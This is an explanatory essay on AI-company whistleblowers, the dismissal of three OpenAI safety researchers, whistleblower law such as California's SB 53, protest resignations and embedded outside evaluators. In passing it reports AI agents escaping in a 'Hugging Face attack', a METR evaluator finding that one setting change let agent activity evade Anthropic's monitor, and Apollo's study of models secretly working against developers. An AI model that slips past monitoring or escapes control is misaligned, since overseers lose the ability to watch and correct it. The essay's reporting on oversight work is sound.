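The last question matters most for other safety staff. Even if the researchers broke a rule, OpenAI could have dismissed them because of their work with outsiders if it had overlooked similar breaches by employees who caused it less trouble. An independent reviewer could compare how OpenAI treated the three with how it treated everyone else who had shared similar material or kept similar access during the previous two years. The board's Safety and Security Committee might be able to order such a review, but it is unclear whether its power to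 demand information about safety covers personnel files.

The researchers say OpenAI has not told even them exactly what they did wrong, and this is the weakest part of the company's case. OpenAI may want to protect their privacy or avoid giving lawyers material for a lawsuit. But Balesni publicly invited the company to write to them directly, and a private letter would not have compromised their privacy. Outsiders have only the researchers' word for what they told Greenblatt and METR, which is the weakest part of their case, but neither side's weakness is enough to settle the dispute.

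A lawsuit could produce more evidence, because a court can order a company to hand over its records. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reports that an engineer sued xAI in a California state court, alleging that the company fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety and discriminatory bias in its chatbot, Grok. But many employment disputes end in a private settlement, and the public learns little more.

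### The letter, the memo and Congress

The three researchers addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They asked OpenAI to admit outside auditors as it had promised, to avoid changes that would make its models harder to monitor, and to reaffirm that employees could raise concerns inside and outside the company. They also asked for written rules on working with outside safety organizations, to make clear what was allowed, but did not ask for their jobs back.

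OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations. It also gave NPR a memo that an unnamed research leader reportedly sent to staff on October 7, the day before the researchers published their letter. The memo "strongly" endorsed the recommendations and denied that OpenAI dismissed people for raising concerns. A company can easily endorse such recommendations, especially when defending itself in public. Written rules on whom employees may talk to and what material they may share would be better evidence of its commitment, because an employee could cite them in a later dispute.

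*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, 2026) pointed out that OpenAI had signed a White House accord on independent evaluation two days before the dismissals. It accused the company of promising to share information with evaluators and then dismissing people for allegedly doing so. Koch, Turner and Scorah help AI whistleblowers, so they aren't neutral. Their criticism is fair if the three people dismissed shared only what their jobs required, but a promise to admit evaluators doesn't let every employee decide what evaluators may see.

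Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman on October 29 seeking a promise that OpenAI would not dismiss whistleblowers who shared safety information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They asked what the three people OpenAI had dismissed had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies.

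The lawmakers' letter also cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives reportedly answered that slower testing would put the launch schedule at risk. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI had left these warnings out of its August reply to an earlier letter. If the report is accurate, the employees told people with the power to act, and the company still put its schedule first.

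The lawmakers asked OpenAI to answer 11 sets of questions by November 13. OpenAI was not required to answer, because a letter from individual members of Congress has no legal force. The company had apparently not published a reply by late November, and the three researchers had apparently not sued.

A state investigation has more power to obtain documents. California sued OpenAI on November 16, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is mainly about the Hugging Face attack and other escapes by OpenAI's agents. It alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies, put rapid growth ahead of safety, and answered subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. The state has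 yet to prove these allegations. If the one about subpoenas is true, investigators depend heavily on employees who are willing to tell them what happened.

### The chilling effect

The effect of the dismissals on other employees depends more on what they believe happened than on the facts. Wang said OpenAI's message to the remaining staff was "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". Employees who don't know what the three did cannot tell which conversations are safe, and may avoid permitted ones too.

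Even a small risk of dismissal can be expensive for someone who is paid largely in stock. Suppose an employee would lose $2 million in stock if dismissed and thinks that, under a vague confidentiality rule, each call with an outside evaluator carries a 1 percent chance of dismissal. The expected cost is $20,000 per call. A clearer rule that cut the risk to 0.01 percent would reduce the cost to $200. Any benefit from the call goes to the public and the employee gains almost nothing, so under the vague rule many people would stop making such calls without being told to.

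A company wants its employees to be somewhat cautious because some of what they know could help a rival or a hacker. That caution does harm when it also discourages useful conversations. Written rules would reduce this harm, but they could also be more restrictive than the informal habits they replaced. For example, a rule that only three named managers may speak to evaluators would be clear, but it would still cut most researchers off from outside advice.

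Nobody has published a measurement of how OpenAI's staff reacted. The three said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak and work as they used to. The three probably still had friends at the company, but they also had an obvious interest in showing that the dismissals did harm. Research on grievances gives some reason to believe them. Employees at the three companies David Lewin studied received worse ratings and fewer promotions after filing appeals, and colleagues could presumably see this.

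OpenAI could test the claim with an anonymous survey asking whether staff had dropped a concern or avoided talking to someone outside the company since October 1. It could also compare the number of safety objections before and after that date. A drop alone would be hard to interpret, because the company had paused some of its riskiest work and employees may have had less to object to. It would be much stronger evidence if staff also reported fear in the survey.

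### Whom SB 53 protects

California's SB 53 requires an anonymous internal channel for safety employees and protects them whether they report through that channel or in another way.

An employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a covered colleague who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. As with the internal channel, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the report concerns a specific catastrophic danger or a breach of the law's own rules. The company may not use a contract to prevent such a report or punish the employee for making one.

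The law also changes what each side has to prove in court. The employee must show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. In the invented example of ten critics, a company that searched only critics' messages might find this difficult, because it would not have discovered the violations without the search and would have no record of dismissing anyone else for them.

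Korbak, Balesni and Wang probably had jobs covered by SB 53, but the law would not necessarily protect them. METR and Redwood Research are private organizations, so information given to them does not count as a protected report, however serious the danger. The three would have a stronger claim based on warnings they gave their managers, if those warnings concerned a specific catastrophic danger. Balesni's general estimate that AI might kill everyone would probably not qualify, since it described no particular activity at OpenAI and he addressed it to the public.

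Their defense is also a poor fit for whistleblower law. A whistleblower usually admits to disclosing something and argues that the law protected the disclosure, but these researchers say they disclosed nothing confidential to outsiders and were only doing their jobs. A court could believe them and still find that OpenAI broke no law, because an at-will employer may legally dismiss someone over a mistaken belief.

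California's older whistleblower law is more useful to ethics staff than SB 53 because it covers employees in any job who report suspected violations of the law to a government agency or to someone in authority at their company. An employee who finds that a hiring model rejects applicants because of their race could be protected for reporting illegal discrimination, even though SB 53 doesn't class that harm as catastrophic. The older law gives little protection to employees who report harmful but legal decisions.

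### The federal bill and European law

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with co-sponsors from both parties. It would protect employees and contractors who report violations of federal law relating to AI, security weaknesses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, or a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Unlike SB 53, the bill would not require the danger to threaten 50 people or a billion dollars in damage.

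Under the bill, an employee could report concerns inside the company, to regulators or to Congress. An employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and go to court if the department took too long. The remedies would include reinstatement and twice the lost pay, and a company could not use an employment contract to take these rights away. Congress had not passed the bill by the end of 2025. In October 2026 the House Democrats were still asking OpenAI for a voluntary promise not to dismiss whistleblowers, which suggests that federal law did not yet give this protection.

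Another federal law, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, lets people reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Someone who reveals a secret to warn about a lawful decision can't rely on this protection.

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers more people, including contractors, job applicants and former employees. From August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act extends the directive to reports of breaches of the act. If someone reports a breach and then suffers harm at work, the harm is presumed to be retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. The directive also protects public statements in some circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act on a report or the public is in imminent danger.

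European law also defines a breach more broadly, to include conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule even if it is not strictly illegal. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a reckless release might count as a breach in Europe but only as a bad decision under American law. But each member state applies the directive through its own laws, and a researcher employed in San Francisco would probably have to rely on American law.

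### Reporting a lawful but dangerous decision

In the hypothetical case of the disputed cyberattack test, the researcher's legal protection depends heavily on the kind of danger and on who is told about it. Suppose the company openly counts the 30 crashed attempts as failures, reports a 35 percent success rate and releases the model. It has broken no law and has arguably followed its own safety framework, but the researcher still thinks the true rate is 50 percent and the safeguards are too weak.

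| Law | Whether it would protect her |
|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes, if she reasonably believes the model poses a specific catastrophic danger and reports to a listed recipient |
| California's older whistleblower law | Probably not, because she suspects no violation of law |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Probably, if Congress passed it and the danger was substantial and specific |
| EU rules | Possibly, if the release defeated the purpose of the AI Act and European law covered her job |

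Under SB 53, she would need reasonable grounds for connecting the test result to a serious attack, though she wouldn't have to be right. A success rate of 50 percent shows that a model can break into a test system, but the company's lawyers would say it doesn't show that the model could cause a billion dollars in damage. She would have a stronger case if the test had imitated the controls of a power grid and she could explain how a criminal would use the model against a real grid.

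The company could not lawfully dismiss her for making that case to the attorney general or her manager. But SB 53 would not protect her if she sent the same test logs to METR or a journalist, and the company could dismiss her for breaking its confidentiality rules. Safety staff often trust outside evaluators more than officials because evaluators understand the tests, so the law fails to protect a conversation that many of them would find most useful.

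An ethics employee at the same company might object that its chatbot encourages lonely people to depend on it. If no law forbids this and no single incident could injure more than 50 people, neither California law would protect the complaint. The employee would have to rely on the company's promise not to retaliate, and the company would decide whether it had kept that promise.

Even a legally protected employee may wait years for a remedy. The Wells Fargo manager dismissed in 2010 waited until 2017 for an order to rehire him, and an AI company could release dozens of models in those seven years.

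## Resignations and outside evaluators

If internal routes fail, an employee can resign and explain why in public. AI companies have also begun to let outside evaluators work in their offices. These evaluators may notice a danger that managers have ignored and report it to directors or the public.

### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organization gets worse, people can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Managers listen more carefully to someone who could easily leave, so a credible threat of exit strengthens voice. The threat disappears once the person has left, and those who care most about quality are often the first to leave.

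One of Hirschman's examples was Nigeria's state railway, which stayed bad despite competition from trucks. The customers most annoyed by its service switched to trucks, so the railway lost the people most likely to demand improvements, and government money covered the lost revenue.

The same thing can happen to a safety team. If five of its 20 members are willing to object to a launch, and four members chosen at random attend each release meeting, the chance that a meeting includes at least one willing objector is 72 percent. If three of the five objectors resign, the chance falls to 43 percent, although the team is only 15 percent smaller. If the company then hires three people who never object, the team is back to 20 members, but the chance falls further, to 37 percent.

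Staff who stay and object risk being ignored. Hirschman discussed American officials who doubted the Vietnam War but did not resign. Their colleagues came to treat them as official dissenters, whose objections were expected and did not need an answer. He also noted that leaving is less of an escape when an organization's actions affect everyone. A railway customer who switches to trucks no longer suffers from late trains, but a researcher who quits an AI company still has to live with what it builds, and so has a reason to keep criticizing it from outside.

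### Jan Leike

After Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that products had taken priority over safety, the company dissolved the team that he and Ilya Sutskever had led. Their departures contributed to the dissolution, which was the opposite of what Leike wanted. Fortune named eight other safety researchers who had left by late August, including John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who joined Anthropic. Some may have followed Leike's example, though they may already have shared his complaints.

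OpenAI's board created its Safety and Security Committee 11 days after Leike published his criticism. The committee may have been a response to him, but the company was also dealing with the scandal over its exit agreements that month. Sam Altman was one of the committee's first members, so it was not initially independent of management.

Later departures were less surprising. Gizmodo compared leading safety work at OpenAI to drumming for Spinal Tap, the fictional band that keeps losing its drummers. A company that has already survived several such resignations has less reason to fear another.

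Tech Brew (2026) reported that Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 over advertising in ChatGPT. OpenAI had promised to label the ads and keep them from influencing answers, but she expected the revenue to tempt the company to override its own rules. OpenAI was already introducing the ads, so her resignation could warn users but came too late to affect the decision to launch them.

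### Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon received unusual support from colleagues who stayed. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Companies need this work to build their next model. On September 7, 2026, he announced his resignation and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports Coxon's view that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

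Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed in public. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade above 10 percent, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligent AI. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team there, wrote in a personal capacity that employees worried more the more senior they were. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so both men had a financial reason to keep quiet. If the company lets them speak but changes nothing, they will be in the same position as Hirschman's official dissenters.

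Coxon's posts drew millions of views. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* that Senator Bernie Sanders responded by promising a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development. Representative Lori Trahan, who had already introduced her own bill, urged Congress to act.

By September 12, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised to admit embedded evaluators. The Hugging Face attack and the employees' July petition had put pressure on them, and Coxon may have added to it. The race he objected to continued. The day after his announcement, OpenAI told reporters that since August 28 it had been training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

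Executives at both companies have argued that safety and progress need not conflict, because more powerful models usually follow users' intentions better. Nolan points out that the consequences can be worse when a more powerful model fails to follow them.

### David Robinson

*OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, reports that David Robinson, who has left OpenAI, led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major releases. In October 2026 he published an essay in The Atlantic arguing that the root problem was the company's culture rather than its rules.

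Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) relays TechCrunch's account of the essay. Robinson wrote that OpenAI's practice of releasing products and then improving their safeguards "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures were growing as the models became more capable. He wanted AI companies to work like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection. In three and a half years he had never met a colleague with experience of making such systems safe. Hiring people with that experience would not be enough, because Boeing employed many and still pressured those who checked its aircraft.

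Robinson wondered whether he should have stayed to fight for changes in staffing and culture, but he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had time even to consider big changes. Such a workload can keep staff from pressing for change even when the company punishes no one. He concluded that stronger incentives for safety had to come from outside. A week later he repeated his criticism of the culture in an NPR interview, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (Simon, 2026).

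OpenAI replied that it paused training or held back models when it needed to slow down, as it had recently done with GPT-6.1 Astra. It also said it was improving security and expanding its work with outside evaluators. Robinson's essay cannot have caused that expansion, because Altman had promised it three weeks earlier. The essay appeared within days of the news that OpenAI had dismissed three other safety researchers, so the public reactions to the two events are hard to separate.

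Some readers questioned Robinson's motives. According to 爱范儿, they wanted anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how much stock they own and have sold. Robinson had disclosed that he had hired a public relations firm, but said the decision to speak was his own. Information about stock would be useful, but it could support either side, and the criticism could be right whether or not the person still holds stock. Someone who still holds it may lose money by criticizing the company, while someone who has sold it can speak frankly without that risk.

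There is no good evidence that Leike, Coxon or Robinson caused a company to make the change they wanted. Their resignations drew attention and added to pressure from other events, but the most certain effect was that the companies lost three critics with inside knowledge. People who resign lose access to company systems, so what they know soon goes out of date.

### What embedded evaluators can find

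Outside evaluators have usually tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo tests whether AI models deceive their developers and would get more work if companies accepted its argument, but the argument is sound because testing a finished model reveals little about whether a company monitors its unfinished ones.

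*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar work. Evaluators would use the company's internal systems, interview staff, attend meetings and read documents such as incident reports. They could then compare what a policy requires with what employees describe and what the systems do.

METR carried out the first assessment of this kind in March 2026. One of its employees spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat the system that monitors the company's AI agents. The evaluator found that changing a single setting made the system mislabel an agent's activity, so the activity escaped monitoring. METR said this fault was "highly non-obvious" to anyone without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Another fault had left some agent activity unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed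 it within a day of METR identifying it.

Evaluators had more difficulty at OpenAI that summer. METR and Redwood Research spent six days there investigating the Hugging Face attack, after planning for two. They could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove nearly all nonpublic information from their report.

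Evaluators can find real faults, but two short assessments don't show whether companies usually fix them or have fewer accidents afterward. Apollo's chief executive and head of research, who have a stake in the idea, also gave Charnock and colleagues comments on their paper.

### Who controls the arrangement

Embedded evaluators work for outside organizations, but the AI company decides whether to let them in. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators take serious findings to a senior employee responsible for safety, such as Anthropic's responsible scaling officer. That person would have to oversee the company's response. If the response were inadequate, the evaluators would go to the board or another oversight body. Eventually they should also be able to alert a government agency in exceptional cases, although companies may be less willing to volunteer for assessments if evaluators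 can do this. METR's report on its work at Anthropic described no formal procedure to follow if Anthropic refused to fix a fault.

A company can limit what evaluators reveal by controlling when their work ends and what they publish. A fixed-term assessment stops on the agreed date even if the evaluators still have questions. An exit clause can also let the company block publication, so the public learns only that an assessment took place. Such a clause might persuade a hesitant company to take part, but Charnock and colleagues want companies to give up the power to suppress findings. They recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months.

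Government inspectors have a stronger position than AI companies' outside evaluators, because the businesses they inspect can't end the arrangement over an unwelcome finding. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, and American slaughterhouses may not slaughter animals for food without a federal inspector present.

Inspectors who stay for years may become too friendly with the people they inspect. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators, having colleagues outside the company review their findings, and making them wait before they take a job with a company they have assessed. Senior American bank examiners already have to wait a year. Evaluators also have to test what managers tell them. Bank examiners apparently failed to do this when they accepted Wells Fargo's explanation for its 700 complaints.

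### OpenAI's promise and its pilots

Altman promised on September 12 that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes their tasks. Apollo is studying whether models secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards a model for success. It can set its own priorities within agreed limits. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work.

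The fourth organization is Transluce, a nonprofit that is reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms and describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will work at OpenAI for four months and may publicly explain the limits on their work.

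| Question | What Charnock and colleagues recommend | OpenAI's pilots |
|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | Whatever comparable employees can, with reasons for any refusal | Selected models and records; OpenAI decides whether Transluce gets more |
| Whom can they talk to? | Relevant staff, in interviews, meetings and internal messages | Apollo can talk freely only to approved employees |
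| How long do they stay? | Continuously | Six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo |
| What can they publish? | Detailed reports, with narrow redactions | Reports with redactions; Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Where do serious concerns go? | A senior safety employee, then the board or another oversight body | Transluce can go to the board's Safety and Security Committee |

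Transluce has some protection against interference. It takes no payment from OpenAI and will give the Safety and Security Committee all its findings, unredacted. It can also tell the public which access requests OpenAI refused. But OpenAI approves the Transluce employees who take part, and Transluce has no guarantee of staying longer than six weeks. The two organizations plan to do a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

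Critics objected most to the limits on talking to employees. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to staff. None could read OpenAI's Slack messages. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

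Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, an employee might tell Apollo that a team had switched off a monitor for a weekend. Apollo could report this if it found the gap in the records. Otherwise it would have to ask OpenAI, and if OpenAI declined to confirm this, Apollo could say only that OpenAI had declined and how that limited the conclusions. The rule keeps rumors out of the report, but it also gives OpenAI some control over facts that only its employees know.

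OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet existed for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen these relationships. Evaluators could ask to speak to employees not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, wrote that the company was giving evaluators "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. A company worried about leaks has good reason to begin cautiously. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots because they were voluntary. He thought they might satisfy the White House accord that OpenAI had signed, but not Altman's promise.

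Before the pilots, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that evaluators could achieve little without enough access, resources and influence on decisions. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo considered the access OpenAI gave it too narrow for a credible assessment. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had treated the task as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo was able to criticize the limits publicly during the pilot, which gives OpenAI a reason to widen access before the final reports appear.

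### Whether evaluators strengthen internal staff or replace them

Evaluators can make an employee's warning harder to dismiss. In the invented case of the disputed cyberattack test, the researcher could ask an embedded evaluator to rerun the 30 crashed attempts. If the evaluator also put the success rate at 50 percent, executives who wanted to dismiss the warning would have to reject two opinions, including one from someone whose promotion they do not control. The evaluator could then take the result to the board.

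Under Apollo's terms at OpenAI, she could have that conversation privately only if she was on the approved list. After the October dismissals, she might not risk it. Charnock and colleagues note that employees may tell evaluators about concerns they have not raised with management, but may also censor themselves when evaluators are present. OpenAI could encourage openness by giving all safety staff written permission to discuss their work with embedded evaluators. This would partly fill a gap in California's SB 53, which does not protect information given to private evaluators.

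Published findings can also reach people internal staff cannot easily address. A November METR report on how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up model development led to calls for new regulation, according to NPR. An Anthropic employee who released the same information without permission could have lost their job.

Executives may treat an outside assessment as a reason to employ fewer safety staff, or managers may take less care because someone else is checking. Evaluators would be poor replacements for safety staff, since six people on a four-month visit cannot follow every model and need employees to tell them what they have missed. The published terms of OpenAI's pilots also give evaluators no power to delay a release.

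Evaluators are even less able to replace ethics staff. OpenAI's four pilots concern whether models behave as their developers intend and whether the company would notice if they did not. None covers discrimination, users' emotional dependence on chatbots or the choice of military customers.

Embedded evaluation could give people who resign a way to remain useful. Charnock and colleagues think it would be impractical to exclude everyone with past ties to AI companies, because so few people have the necessary expertise. A researcher who left in protest could join an evaluation group and examine a similar system at another company, as long as the group disclosed and managed any conflict of interest. Evaluating their former employer would be harder if the company could reject individual evaluators, as OpenAI can under its agreement with Transluce.
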